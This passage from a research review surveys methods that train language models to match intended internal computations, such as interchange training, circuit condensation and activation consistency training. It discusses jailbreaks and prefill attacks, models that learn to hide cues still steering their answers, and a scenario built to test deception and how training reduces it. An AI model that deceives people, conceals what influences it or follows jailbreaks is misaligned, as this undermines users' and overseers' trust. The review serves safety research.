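Swap training tests only the sites that the designer has assigned. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, noticed that the rest of the network can still influence the output. Their example is a network of three parts. The assigned part computes 3x + 2, as it should, but a second part adds x and a third subtracts it. With x = 1 in the base and x = 4 in the source, swapping the assigned part gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the causal model predicts. But swapping the second part, which ordinary swap training never does, gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the output should have stayed at 5.

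Their remedy, *strict interchange intervention training*, adds a third loss. The algorithm also swaps activations at sites that correspond to no variable in the causal model, and penalises the network if its output then differs from the correct answer for the base input. Training therefore specifies a role for every part of the network, including the parts that should have no effect.

Gupta and colleagues wanted networks with known circuits to test interpretability tools. A compiler called Tracr can turn a short program into a transformer, but most of the transformer's weights are zero, unlike a trained network's. The researchers therefore used the compiled transformers as causal models and trained more realistic networks to match them. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 such networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit from a language model.

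The researchers evaluated in detail 16 of the program-based networks and the one with the language-model circuit. They had trained the 16 until both interchange accuracy and its strict counterpart, the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged, reached 100% on validation data. On test data, most swaps outside the circuit had no effect, and swaps at the worst site in any of the 17 networks changed 9% of outputs. Networks trained without the strictness loss also reached 100% interchange accuracy, even though parts outside their circuits often had large effects that this measure does not detect.

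The strict version can also miss a part that the network depends on, because swapping has no effect if the part contributes the same constant on every input. When the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some parts outside the circuits had large effects, and in one network zeroing the worst part changed every output. They note that many researchers consider this test unreliable, because zero may be a value the network never encounters. Still, the result is consistent with the loss, which only penalizes variation in these parts that matters on the task's inputs.

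Strict training can also fail to produce a working network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied it to 30 more programs. One program didn't compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's outputs on held-out inputs, leaving eight usable networks. The programs were short and had exact causal models, so a complete description doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

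Training time also varies. Most InterpBench networks took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics processor. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, used strict training on a six-layer network that identifies who receives something in a sentence. That network has only 64 activations per position, but training it took 70 hours on one H100, a much more powerful chip.

### Using a network as the causal model

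A second network can take the place of the written causal model. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) used this approach for distillation, which trains a small student network to imitate a larger teacher. They matched layers of a 12-layer BERT teacher with layers of three- and six-layer students. They then swapped activations within each network and trained the student to give the same output as the teacher after each swap, alongside the usual distillation losses.

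With the best settings, the six-layer student's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts missing words, fell from 15.69 to 13.45. Its average score on a set of language-understanding tasks rose from 75.80 to 77.14, and its share of exact answers on a reading test rose from 70.23% to 71.96%. These gains are modest but show that swap training can help a general language model. Nobody had described what the teacher computed, though, and distillation can only pass on a computation that a network already performs.

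*CAuSE* (2025) uses a similar arrangement to train an explainer for the decisions of a classifier that combines several types of input, such as images and text. It uses interchange interventions to train the explainer to follow the classifier's internal decision process as well as its outputs.

### Glucose prediction

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) applied the method to a medical problem for which experts had already written a detailed causal model. The researchers used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that US regulators accept as a substitute for some preclinical trials. Its equations describe 13 quantities, such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the liver. The researchers built a network with one module for each quantity and trained it on simulated patients to predict blood glucose 30, 45,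 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast. They then tested it on 30 other simulated patients.

The method can't handle the simulator's feedback loops in a network that predicts the result in a single step, so the researchers first removed the terms that created the loops. With the simplified simulator, swap training gave lower average errors at all four times. With the regular simulator, none of the four network designs improved on every measure at every time. The ranges of error also overlapped, and the researchers had too little data to test whether the differences were statistically significant. Their best network for the regular simulator was less accurate than the best published models, but those models were tested on different patients.

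The swap loss can also be broken down by variable. It was highest for glucose in the blood plasma and the body's tissues, so the researchers could see that the network had learned those parts of the simulator least well. Simplifying the simulator made its predictions less realistic, so a designer may have to choose between a description that a network can match and one that is accurate. Esponera and Cinà warn that the training will impose a wrong causal model as readily as a right one.

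### Training a model to report its own activations

The recent use most closely related to honesty is in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026). Tang, Kim and colleagues trained language models to report internal quantities, such as how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. They could check each report exactly because the neuron's true activation is known.

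Models trained only on correct reports did well on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's activation with another value during the run, the reports mostly did not reflect the new value, especially for neurons in later layers at earlier words. The models had learned to guess the activation from the surrounding text, which the researchers call *causal bypass*.

They addressed this by making such replacements during training and penalising any difference between the report and the new value. The idea is the same as in swap training, except that the new values were random numbers instead of values from a source input. The loss also rewarded correct reports of natural activations and discouraged changes to the model's other outputs. This training removed most of the bypass, and reports of natural activations also became more accurate, particularly on text unlike the training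 data.

Models trained on some neurons or layers could not report on others. Many of the same attention heads carried both natural and replaced values to the report, but the two sets were not identical, and some heads attended to the relevant word specifically when the inserted value was large. Part of the success on replaced values may therefore come from a mechanism that responds to the replacement itself.

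### What the method needs

The method needs a causal model, a site in the network for each variable, and informative swaps. A person can write complete causal models for programs, digit pointers and brackets. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) contrasts this reliance on the researcher with its own approach, in which a network learns from the effects of interventions on itself. That approach needs no causal model, but it also gives up the aim of imposing a particular one.

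Whether training works can depend on the choice of site. In the digit task, Geiger and colleagues had to place each variable directly above its part of the image, and later layers didn't work. If designers don't know where a variable belongs, they can search for it with distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of the activations to find directions whose values can be swapped with the expected effect. But *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that some training objectives for this search keep rewarding a larger effect, so that the learned swap moves the output further than swapping the whole state would. The measured effect can therefore come from training the swap rather than from the network itself.

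A swap is informative if it would expose a wrong computation. In the AND network, only a quarter of the swaps changed the answer, and in the digit task, informative swaps had to cross quadrants. A designer who draws pairs at random may get very few informative swaps.

A causal model of honesty could have one variable for what the language model believes about a question, and a rule that the answer must state that belief. If the belief is swapped for another, the answer should change to match. That rule is easy to write, but nobody can write the rule that gives a model's belief for any input, so the designer doesn't know which answer to require after a swap. Using the truth instead would train the model to say what the designer thinks is true, even where the model believes something else. It is also unclear which activations to swap. A probe may find a direction related to truth, but a belief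 could be spread over many activations. Tang and colleagues chose single neurons partly because high-level concepts are so hard to intervene on.

Designers could start with questions whose answers the model almost certainly knows, such as the capital of France. They can easily label the model's beliefs about these answers and swap them. But a model has little reason to lie about such things. The swaps that would matter most involve situations where it does have a reason to lie, and designers have the least idea what the model believes in those situations.

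## Can a circuit in a language model be made a training target?

Designers can seldom write a causal model of what a language model does, but they can often find the circuit it already uses for a simple behaviour. Several methods use that circuit in training, either to make it smaller and easier to find or to replace it. If a network judges bracket strings by Equal-Count, shrinking its Equal-Count circuit helps a researcher notice that the network uses the wrong rule, but correcting the rule requires replacing that circuit with one for Nested.

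### Shrinking the circuit for one behaviour

Researchers usually search for a circuit in a finished model, and the search often returns hundreds of connections. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trains the model so that the circuit needs fewer connections.

The method treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and the MLPs, the blocks in each layer that process one position at a time. Each node can pass information to every later node, which gives 2,041 possible connections in the small model GPT-2 and 43,993 in Qwen3-4B.

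One of the behaviours is indirect object identification. After "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". Each prompt has a corrupted version, in which a third name replaces the second "Tom", so the text no longer points to Anna. To close a connection, the method replaces what it carries with what it would carry on the corrupted prompt, much as in an interchange intervention. The input to part r is then

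x_r = Σ_w [ z_wr a_w + (1 − z_wr) ã_w ]

where a_w is the output of an earlier part w on the original prompt, ã_w is its output on the corrupted prompt, and z_wr is 1 for an open connection and 0 for a closed one.

Only an *adapter* is trainable, a small set of extra weights θ added to the frozen original ones. The goal is to

minimise ‖z‖₀ over z and θ, subject to acc(z, θ) ≥ acc_full − 0.05 and ρ(θ) ≤ 1.05.

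Here ‖z‖₀ is the number of open connections, acc(z, θ) is accuracy on the behaviour through those connections, and acc_full is the accuracy with every connection open. ρ(θ) is the adapted model's perplexity on other text divided by the original model's, so the second condition protects general ability. There are far too many combinations of connections to try them all, so the method works in rounds:

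1. Estimate from gradients how much the output depends on each open connection.
2. Close the weakest 30%.
3. Train the adapter for up to 500 steps to reproduce the original model's outputs through the remaining connections.
4. Test the result on held-out prompts. If accuracy or general ability has fallen too far, restore the previous state and try a cut half as large, down to 5%.

Ten successful cuts of 30% would take GPT-2 from 2,041 connections to 58, the size of the circuit the method found for indirect objects. Runs usually take more attempts, with a median of 32.

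The loss in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's probabilities for the next word are from the original's. Senthil Kumar chose it over a loss on correct answers because an adapter trained on answers could relearn them through the remaining connections, and the small circuit would then no longer describe the original computation. Matching the probabilities is stricter because the adapted model must also reproduce the original's mistakes and second choices.

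However, as Senthil Kumar acknowledges, this constrains outputs but not internal computation. Haskins and Adams (2025) found in *Distilled Circuits* that students in ordinary distillation can reorganise, compress or drop parts of the teacher's computation.

### How much smaller the circuits became

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours on eight models with up to four billion parameters. The other three were making a verb agree with its subject, continuing a repeated pattern (induction), and filling in an argument name in a Python docstring. The condensed circuit was smaller than the one found by the strongest search of the unmodified model in 30 of 32 settings, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without training the adapter, the same procedure returned larger circuits in 29 of 32 settings, by a factor of 7.4 on average, so most of the gain came from changing the weights rather than from a better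 search.

| Behaviour | Average reduction in size | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy without the circuit | Accuracy without as many random connections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect objects | 17.7× | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Verb agreement | 5.1× | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Induction | 18.2× | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Docstrings | 2.7× | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The last two columns show that the adapted model depends on the small circuit even when every other connection is open. For indirect objects, accuracy without the circuit is close to chance (0.50). The effect was also specific to the chosen behaviour. After training on indirect objects, the circuit that a standard search found for that behaviour was 16 times smaller than before, while the circuits for the other three behaviours stayed the same size.

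A researcher can test every subset of a small circuit, which is impossible for a large one. A circuit of 13 connections, for example, has 8,192 subsets. Senthil Kumar tested 19 circuits this way and found that 11 had no smaller subset that still worked.

The training made text prediction worse. The controller kept perplexity within 5% of the original on its own test prompts, but perplexity rose by a median of 9% on Wikipedia text that the controller never used.

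### A check against a known mechanism

Indirect object identification is useful here because Kevin Wang and colleagues had already mapped GPT-2's mechanism for it in 2023. They assigned roles to 26 attention heads. In their account, some heads detect the repeated name, *subject-inhibition heads* steer later heads away from it, and *name movers* copy the remaining name to the output.

The condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which have a role in the map. A search of the unmodified model for a circuit with the same accuracy returned 61 heads, 36 of them without a documented role. The condensed circuit is enough to perform the task and has far fewer undocumented heads, but it isn't the whole mechanism because it leaves out nine of the 26 mapped heads. Three of those nine are backup name movers, which mostly matter when the main ones are disabled.

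Senthil Kumar then swapped the value that the map assigns to the subject-inhibition heads and checked whether the answer changed as the map predicts. It did in 93% of cases for the condensed circuit, 73.5% for the matched circuit in the unmodified model, and 64.5% for the whole unmodified model. The loss did not reward agreement with the map, so this is a held-out check.

A small circuit also has fewer connections that can bypass a swap, so closing connections may account for some of the improvement. To compare circuits of equal size, Senthil Kumar cut the unmodified model's circuit down to the same number of connections. It stopped working in two of three runs. In the third, it agreed with the map in 84.5% of cases, against 96.5% for the condensed circuit, which suggests that training improved the agreement beyond what the smaller size alone would.

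Most of the evidence supports using the method to make an existing computation easier to find. A search of the original model typically ranks all of the condensed circuit's connections as important, and the condensed circuit gives the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. If the original model used Equal-Count, the method would train the model to preserve Equal-Count's outputs, including its mistakes on any diverging inputs in the training prompts.

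One control experiment is relevant to installing a different circuit. Senthil Kumar chose random connections, as many as in the condensed circuit, and trained the adapter for up to 2,000 steps to carry the behaviour through them. The random connections didn't match the condensed circuit's accuracy in any of the 32 settings. An adapter apparently can't move a behaviour to arbitrary connections, though a designer would choose them more carefully.

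### Sparser attention for every behaviour

Condensation has to be repeated for each behaviour. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, simplify a whole model at once. In ordinary attention, every position receives at least a little information from every earlier position. The researchers add a gate to each of these links that is either open or closed, and train the model to

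minimise Σ_l E|A_l| subject to CE ≤ τ.

E|A_l| is the expected number of open links in layer l, CE is the usual loss for predicting the next word, and τ is a limit set close to the original model's loss. Training gradually puts more weight on closing links while CE is below τ, and reduces that weight when predictions get worse.

GPT-2 ended up with 0.22% of its attention links open, and its loss rose by about 0.02. For the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo, the figures were 0.44% and about 0.04. On tasks such as indirect object identification, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The researchers needed nine heads instead of 61 to explain 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on a copying task.

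This is strong evidence that models can work with far fewer attention links than they normally use. But the objective contains no description of any behaviour, so it can't favour the intended computation over another that needs equally few links. On the bracket task, pressure toward simplicity could even favour the wrong computation, Equal-Count, because it doesn't need the record of drops.

Draye and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to add two-digit numbers. The ordinary model spread information about the digits over all positions. The sparse model attended to the two digits being added, then to the carry only when the sum required it. Here the pressure toward sparsity did produce a different and more readable procedure, but the researchers had not specified it in advance.

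### Copying a circuit from a larger model

A designer who wants a particular computation can take it from a model that already performs it. The distillation method of Wu and colleagues matched whole layers of a teacher and a student. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, match only the attention heads in a known circuit, using a Llama model with eight billion parameters as the teacher and models with one and three billion as students. Their loss is

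L = L_task + λ Σ_c [ 1 − CKA(K_s, K_t) ],

where the sum runs over pairs c of a student head and a teacher head. For each head, the table K records how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs in a batch. CKA, or centered kernel alignment, compares the two tables and equals 1 if they have the same pattern. Two heads can therefore match even if they have different numbers of activations.

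In the first task, the model reads which objects are in which boxes and must name the contents of one box. In the second, which tests theory of mind, the model must say where a character believes an object is after someone else has moved it. The table gives accuracy for the three-billion-parameter student.

| Training | Boxes | Beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's outputs, all weights | 0.78 | 0.63 |
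| Teacher's outputs, circuit heads only | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| The same, plus randomly paired heads | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| The same, plus whole layers | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| The same, plus matched heads | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Teacher, for comparison | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Matching the right heads helped and matching random ones did harm, although the advantage over matching whole layers was small on the belief task.

Wadhwa and colleagues also tested whether the smallest student had acquired the teacher's mechanism. On new prompts, CKA between paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, but training had optimized for CKA. Two measurements that were not part of the loss are better evidence. In the teacher, certain heads attend to the object in the requested box. The corresponding student heads increased their share of attention to that object from 0.37 to 0.56, compared with 0.44 after training on outputs alone. The researchers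 also ranked the heads by their causal effect on the answer. The correlation between student and teacher rankings rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after training on outputs alone.

This is the best support among these methods for installing a chosen computation, but the transfer was partial and the rule for pairing heads is crude. In effect, it pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models with similar accuracy, regardless of how much accuracy each model lost. If removing a student head lowers accuracy from 0.72 to 0.70, the rule would pair it with a teacher head whose removal lowers accuracy from 0.85 to 0.70, even though the student lost 0.02 and the teacher lost 0.15. The method also requires a student that already has a weak version of the ability, so it can't install something that neither model does.

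### Training only the weights in a circuit

A simpler approach is to find the circuit for a task and fine-tune only the circuit's weights. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses this approach to adapt models to low-resource languages, and *RESCUE* (2026) uses it to repair errors.

In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared a model's correct and incorrect solutions to mathematical word problems to find the word at which the incorrect one went wrong. They then located the attention heads and neurons that favoured the right word and trained only those. In one model, this raised accuracy by 11.4 percentage points while changing 1.59% of the components.

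The gain probably came mostly from the careful choice of training examples rather than from the circuit. When the researchers used the same examples but let every component change, accuracy in that model rose by 12.1 points. Averaged over the four models they tested, both methods raised accuracy by about seven points and changed general abilities little.

Comparisons with random components support the same conclusion. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned 800 circuit components of the model Mistral-7B on arithmetic. This worked better than training the whole model but no better than training 800 random components. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a similar null result for a question-answering task. Training 30% of the weights did much less damage to general language ability than training all of them, whether the 30% came from a circuit or were chosen at random.

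Chen and colleagues explain their result by noting that circuits change during training. Fine-tuning replaced many of the important components, even for a task on which the model already scored above 85%. Restricting training based on the old circuit can therefore freeze components that the model would otherwise have learned to use. The circuits' attention heads changed more than their MLPs, which may be why the approach has looked better in work on editing facts, where MLPs matter most.

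The results were much better when the researchers first fine-tuned the model freely, located the resulting circuit, and then trained only those components from the start. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) estimate that circuit before full fine-tuning by training briefly on 1% of the data and extrapolating. Their estimate shows where ordinary training is likely to put an ability, which may not be where a designer wants it.

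Restricting training to a circuit determines which weights may change but not what they should compute. The method can strengthen an ability, but it gives little reason to expect that the model will learn the intended algorithm. Later training can also undo a circuit that a designer has put in place. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares models before and after conversion to a different way of generating text. In one pair, on a task that requires building a sum to reach a target number, the 1,000 most important connections before conversion overlapped by less than 1% with the 1,000 most important after it.

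### Whether a circuit belongs to one behaviour

A circuit makes a good target only if it recurs across examples of a behaviour and differs from the circuits for other behaviours. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both properties on six tasks and five models. They found a circuit for each example and kept the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples.

When the parts were whole attention heads and MLPs, these common parts made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. But disabling a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit, and the circuits shared many MLPs. When the parts were individual neurons, disabling a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than disabling another task's neurons, but the common neurons made up only 3.9% of each example's circuit.

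Training on a circuit of heads and MLPs could affect many behaviours at once, while a circuit of neurons would leave out most of what the model uses on any given example. Condensation partly avoids this problem by selecting connections instead of whole components, and it changed circuit size only for the chosen behaviour. Repeated runs also produced similar circuits, with a median overlap of 53% to 83%, depending on the behaviour.

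The choice of search method is a more serious difficulty, because several different circuits can explain a behaviour equally well. Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same task and got circuits of heads and MLPs that overlapped by only 23%. When they applied one of those methods to two different tasks, the circuits overlapped by 56%. Senthil Kumar's main runs all ranked connections with a version of that method, so their agreement doesn't show that a different method would have found the same circuit.

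## What happens when activations are trained to match those of intended behaviour?

If a model already behaves as intended on some inputs, designers can use its activations on those inputs as training targets, without finding a circuit or describing the computation that produces the behaviour. For example, a language model may answer a plain question correctly but give a wrong answer when the user suggests one. A designer can record the activations on the plain question and train the model to produce similar ones when the suggestion is present.

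Such losses have the general form

L(w) = E_(x,r) Σ_(l,t) d( h_w(x; l, t), h_ref(r; l, t) )

Here x is an input on which the model should change, and r is the reference input paired with it. h_w(x; l, t) is the list of activations at layer l and token t (a word or part of a word), and h_ref(r; l, t) is the matching list from the reference run. The function d is a distance, usually the sum of squared differences. Each choice in the formula commits the designer to something:

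- The reference must come from an input on which the model computes what the designer wants. Training copies any flaw in that computation, and it treats every difference between the two runs as an error, even a difference the model needs.
- Matching a single layer leaves later layers free to restore the difference, because attention can return to earlier tokens. Matching every layer closes more of these routes but also restricts unrelated parts of the computation.
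- The chosen tokens need counterparts in both inputs. The loss places no direct constraint on activations at other tokens.
- Squared distance gives every direction in the activations the same importance. Suppose two runs differ by 1 in each of 100 directions, and only one direction affects the answer. Training could remove the other 99 differences and cut the loss by 99% without changing the answer.

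An early version used a direction instead of a paired input. *Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou and colleagues, introduced low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) as part of a broader programme for reading and controlling concepts in a model's activations. According to *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), LoRRA puts opposite instructions, such as to be honest or dishonest, before the same inputs and takes the main direction v in which the activations differ. It then trains a small adapter to shift the activations along v, toward a target of roughly h₀ + αv, where h₀ is the original model's activations and α sets the size of the shift.

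This assumes that one direction represents the concept well enough on every input. *Representation Engineering* warns that a method that reads a concept well may not control it. Successful control is therefore better evidence than successful reading that the model uses the direction.

### Matching a manipulated prompt to a clean one

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training (ACT). They wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into fulfilling a harmful request. Each training pair has a clean prompt and a wrapped one, which adds a suggested answer or a jailbreak. ACT minimises

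E_(l,t) ‖ h_w(wrapped; l, t) − h_w₀(clean; l, t) ‖²

where w₀ is the weights before training and h is the residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to. The reference activations are fixed, so the model can't lower the loss by changing how it processes the clean prompt.

Suppose the clean prompt is "What is 2 + 2?" and the wrapped one is "I'm fairly sure it's 5. What is 2 + 2?" ACT compares activations only on the tokens that end both prompts, which here are the question, because training on all positions made the models behave erratically. The question's activations differ between the two prompts because attention carries information forward from the suggestion that the answer is 5. To match the clean prompt's activations, the model has to stop the suggestion from affecting how it processes the question.

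Before training anything, the researchers tested whether perfectly matching activations would help. They ran the small model Gemma 2 2B on wrapped prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts, at every layer and every prompt token. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised the figure only to 65%. The overwriting stopped where the response began, so the model could still attend to the suggestion while generating its answer, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

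ACT brought the same model to 64%, well short of what overwriting achieved. Updating only the second half of the layers brought it to 60%, so the earlier layers seem to matter for sycophancy too.

### The same aim imposed on outputs

Irpan and colleagues compared ACT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024. BCT records the model's response to the clean prompt and trains the model to give that response to the wrapped prompt. It has the same aim as ACT but doesn't require the activations to match.

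For sycophancy, the researchers trained on multiple-choice questions from three datasets and tested on a fourth, MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. For jailbreaks, they trained on 830 to 1,330 pairs in which the model refused the clean request but complied with the wrapped one. The tests included jailbreaks absent from the training data. The table's sycophancy columns show the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the suggested wrong answer, and its jailbreak columns show the attack success rate on one of the two test sets.

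| Model | Avoids suggestion: before | ACT | BCT | Jailbreaks succeed: before | ACT | BCT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

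ACT and BCT worked about equally well against sycophancy in the Gemma models, but ACT hardly helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable of the five models. BCT was much better against jailbreaks. Because ACT constrains the computation more directly, Irpan and colleagues had expected it either to be too hard to train or to work much better than BCT, but neither happened.

ACT caused fewer needless refusals than BCT. Gemini answered 98% of harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks before training, 95% after ACT and 73% after BCT, although some milder BCT settings lowered the rate less. In the sycophancy experiments, neither method changed any model's accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions by more than 2.5 percentage points. By contrast, fine-tuning Gemini on old responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its accuracy from 90% to 66%.

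Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, repeated the sycophancy comparison on five open models and got a different ranking. They measured how much more often a model picks a wrong answer when the prompt suggests it. On held-out prompts, ACT reduced this effect to an average of 4% of its original size, but BCT reduced it only to 78%. It is unclear why the results differ. Gautam and colleagues trained small adapters, while Irpan and colleagues updated the attention weights, so the setup may matter as much as the choice between training on activations and training on outputs.

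ACT's near-total success also didn't carry over to a different format. On a sycophancy test from Anthropic, where a model with no sycophancy would score 50%, ACT lowered the average only from 90% to 80%. The models had apparently learned to resist suggested answers to multiple-choice questions, which is much narrower than avoiding sycophancy in general.

### How the two methods change the model

If ACT and BCT led to the same internal solution, training on one loss should reduce the other. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses in Gemma 3 4B and found that it didn't. BCT made the answers more consistent but moved the activations on clean and wrapped prompts further apart. ACT brought the activations together but barely reduced the BCT loss. Training Gemini on both losses gave about the same jailbreak resistance as BCT alone, perhaps because the gradient from BCT was much larger.

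Gautam and colleagues found the same difference with two new losses, one that matches activations inside the MLPs and one that matches each head's attention pattern. Training on ACT or either new loss reduced all three activation-based losses, but training on BCT did not. The activation-based methods also shifted the model's activations in similar directions, while BCT shifted them in a different direction.

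They then tested whether those shifts affect the answer, using prompts on which Gemma 3 4B originally gave the suggested wrong answer but gave the right one after activation-based training. Copying a single mid-layer activation from the trained model into the original recovered 78% of the accuracy gain. The training had therefore changed values that help determine the answer, not only the signature that the loss measures. But this doesn't show that the trained model processes a wrapped prompt as it would a clean one, since many different changes could stop it from giving the suggested answer.

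BCT made the models behave more consistently, even though it increased activation distance. Activation distance can therefore be a misleading test of consistency.

### When there is nothing to match

In a *prefill attack*, the attacker makes a harmful request and also writes the start of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is how", which the model then continues. ACT can't help here because it matches activations only on the request. Language models process text from left to right, so those activations can't depend on the words that come after. They are the same with and without the attack, and the ACT loss therefore starts at zero. Gautam and colleagues found that BCT, which trains the model's output after the inserted words, eliminated the effect of these attacks on their test set.

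Some Gemma models produce increasingly distressed responses when a user keeps rejecting their answers. Gautam and colleagues tried to keep the model calm over 20 rejections, using its response to the original question as the reference. BCT nearly eliminated the distress, but all three activation-based methods made it worse. The researchers point out that long conversations are hard to match because the earlier answers and rejections have no counterpart in the clean prompt. They also suspect that matching every direction equally dilutes the few that matter for distress, as in the example with 100 directions.

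Side effects also depend on what the training matches. In another experiment, the researchers placed biographical facts about a famous person before a question, which can lead a model to adopt that person's identity. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to ignore facts about Hitler and tested it on 44 real and fictional people. With 32 facts, it adopted harmful identities 93% of the time before training, 39% after ACT and never after BCT. Matching MLP activations also stopped the model from adopting any identity, but its score for answering safely when given facts about harmless people, such as Marie Curie, fell from 90 to 60 out of 100. BCT raised that score to 100.

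Some effects extended beyond the training format. Training one model to match MLP activations on sycophancy prompts reduced the effect of prefill attacks from 52 to 34 percentage points. The same training made the model's responses more distressed under repeated rejection.

### What the match takes away

A clean prompt contains no suggestion, so a response to it never mentions one. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that training a model to match its whole responses or activations on clean prompts can therefore teach it to stop mentioning a suggestion that still influences it.

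They tested this for BCT on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, which both reasoned in writing before answering. On questions where a cue still changed the answer, the models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT, even when that type of cue was not in the training data. When the researchers instead trained the models on pairs of identical clean prompts, mentions stayed near their original rate, so the consistency training itself probably caused the decline.

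Their alternative uses reinforcement learning to match only how often the model follows the cue. If p is that rate on the wrapped prompt and p_ref is the rate at which the model picks the same option on the clean prompt, each response receives the reward

−(p − p_ref)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the response follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. With p = 0.40 and p_ref = 0.05, a response that follows the cue gets −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14, whatever the reasoning says. This reduced cue-following on new types of cue at least as well as BCT and mostly preserved mentions of the cue, although GPT OSS 20B mentioned the cue it was trained on less often.

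Imran and colleagues did not run ACT, so nobody knows whether it has the same effect. There is reason for concern, because ACT trains the model to remove traces of the suggestion from the activations it matches. A probe on those activations may then fail to detect the suggestion, even if the model reads it directly while writing its response.

Consistency also helps only if the reference behaviour is good. Irpan and colleagues filtered their jailbreak data because a model that complies with a clean harmful request would otherwise learn to comply more consistently. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* reports tests of seven consistency methods on 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but they made sycophancy worse.

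### Matching prompts about oneself and about others

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, used activation matching to reduce deception. They drew on neuroscience findings that the brain's responses to one's own distress and to other people's tend to be more similar in people who perform extreme acts of altruism, and less similar in people with psychopathic traits. The researchers reasoned that a model might be less likely to deceive others if it represented them more as it represents itself.

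In their main test, the model shares a house with a burglar named Bob. One room holds a cheap object and another holds an expensive one. Both the model and Bob want to steal the expensive object, but only the model knows where it is. Bob asks which room to go to, and the researchers count it as deception if the model names the room with the cheap object.

The training prompts come in pairs. In the first prompt, the model has the goal of stealing an object and must suggest a room to itself. In the second, Bob has that goal and the model must suggest a room to Bob. The loss is the mean squared difference between the outputs of one attention layer on the two prompts. A model presumably wouldn't send itself to the wrong room, so the prompt about itself serves as the honest reference.

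The researchers trained each model with five random seeds and tested it on 250 versions of the scenario, with rooms and objects that did not appear in training. MT-Bench tests general conversational ability and is scored out of 10.

| Model | Deceptive answers: before | With a request to be honest | After training | MT-Bench: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.26 | 7.30 |
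| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81 | 8.40 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96 | 8.50 |

These effects are large for a loss that uses no examples of honest answers, and they carried over to scenarios with different stories. When the model and Bob were on a treasure hunt, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the two larger models but didn't fall in Mistral. In an escape room, it fell to 7% in Gemma, below 1% in CalmeRys and 59% in Mistral.

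### Is the model more honest, or has it lost a distinction?

The main objection is that a useful assistant has to distinguish itself from others. For example, if a user asks for a sandwich, the assistant shouldn't make one for itself. The loss penalises any difference between the activations on the two prompts at the chosen layer, so training could lower it by making the model confuse Bob's goals with its own.

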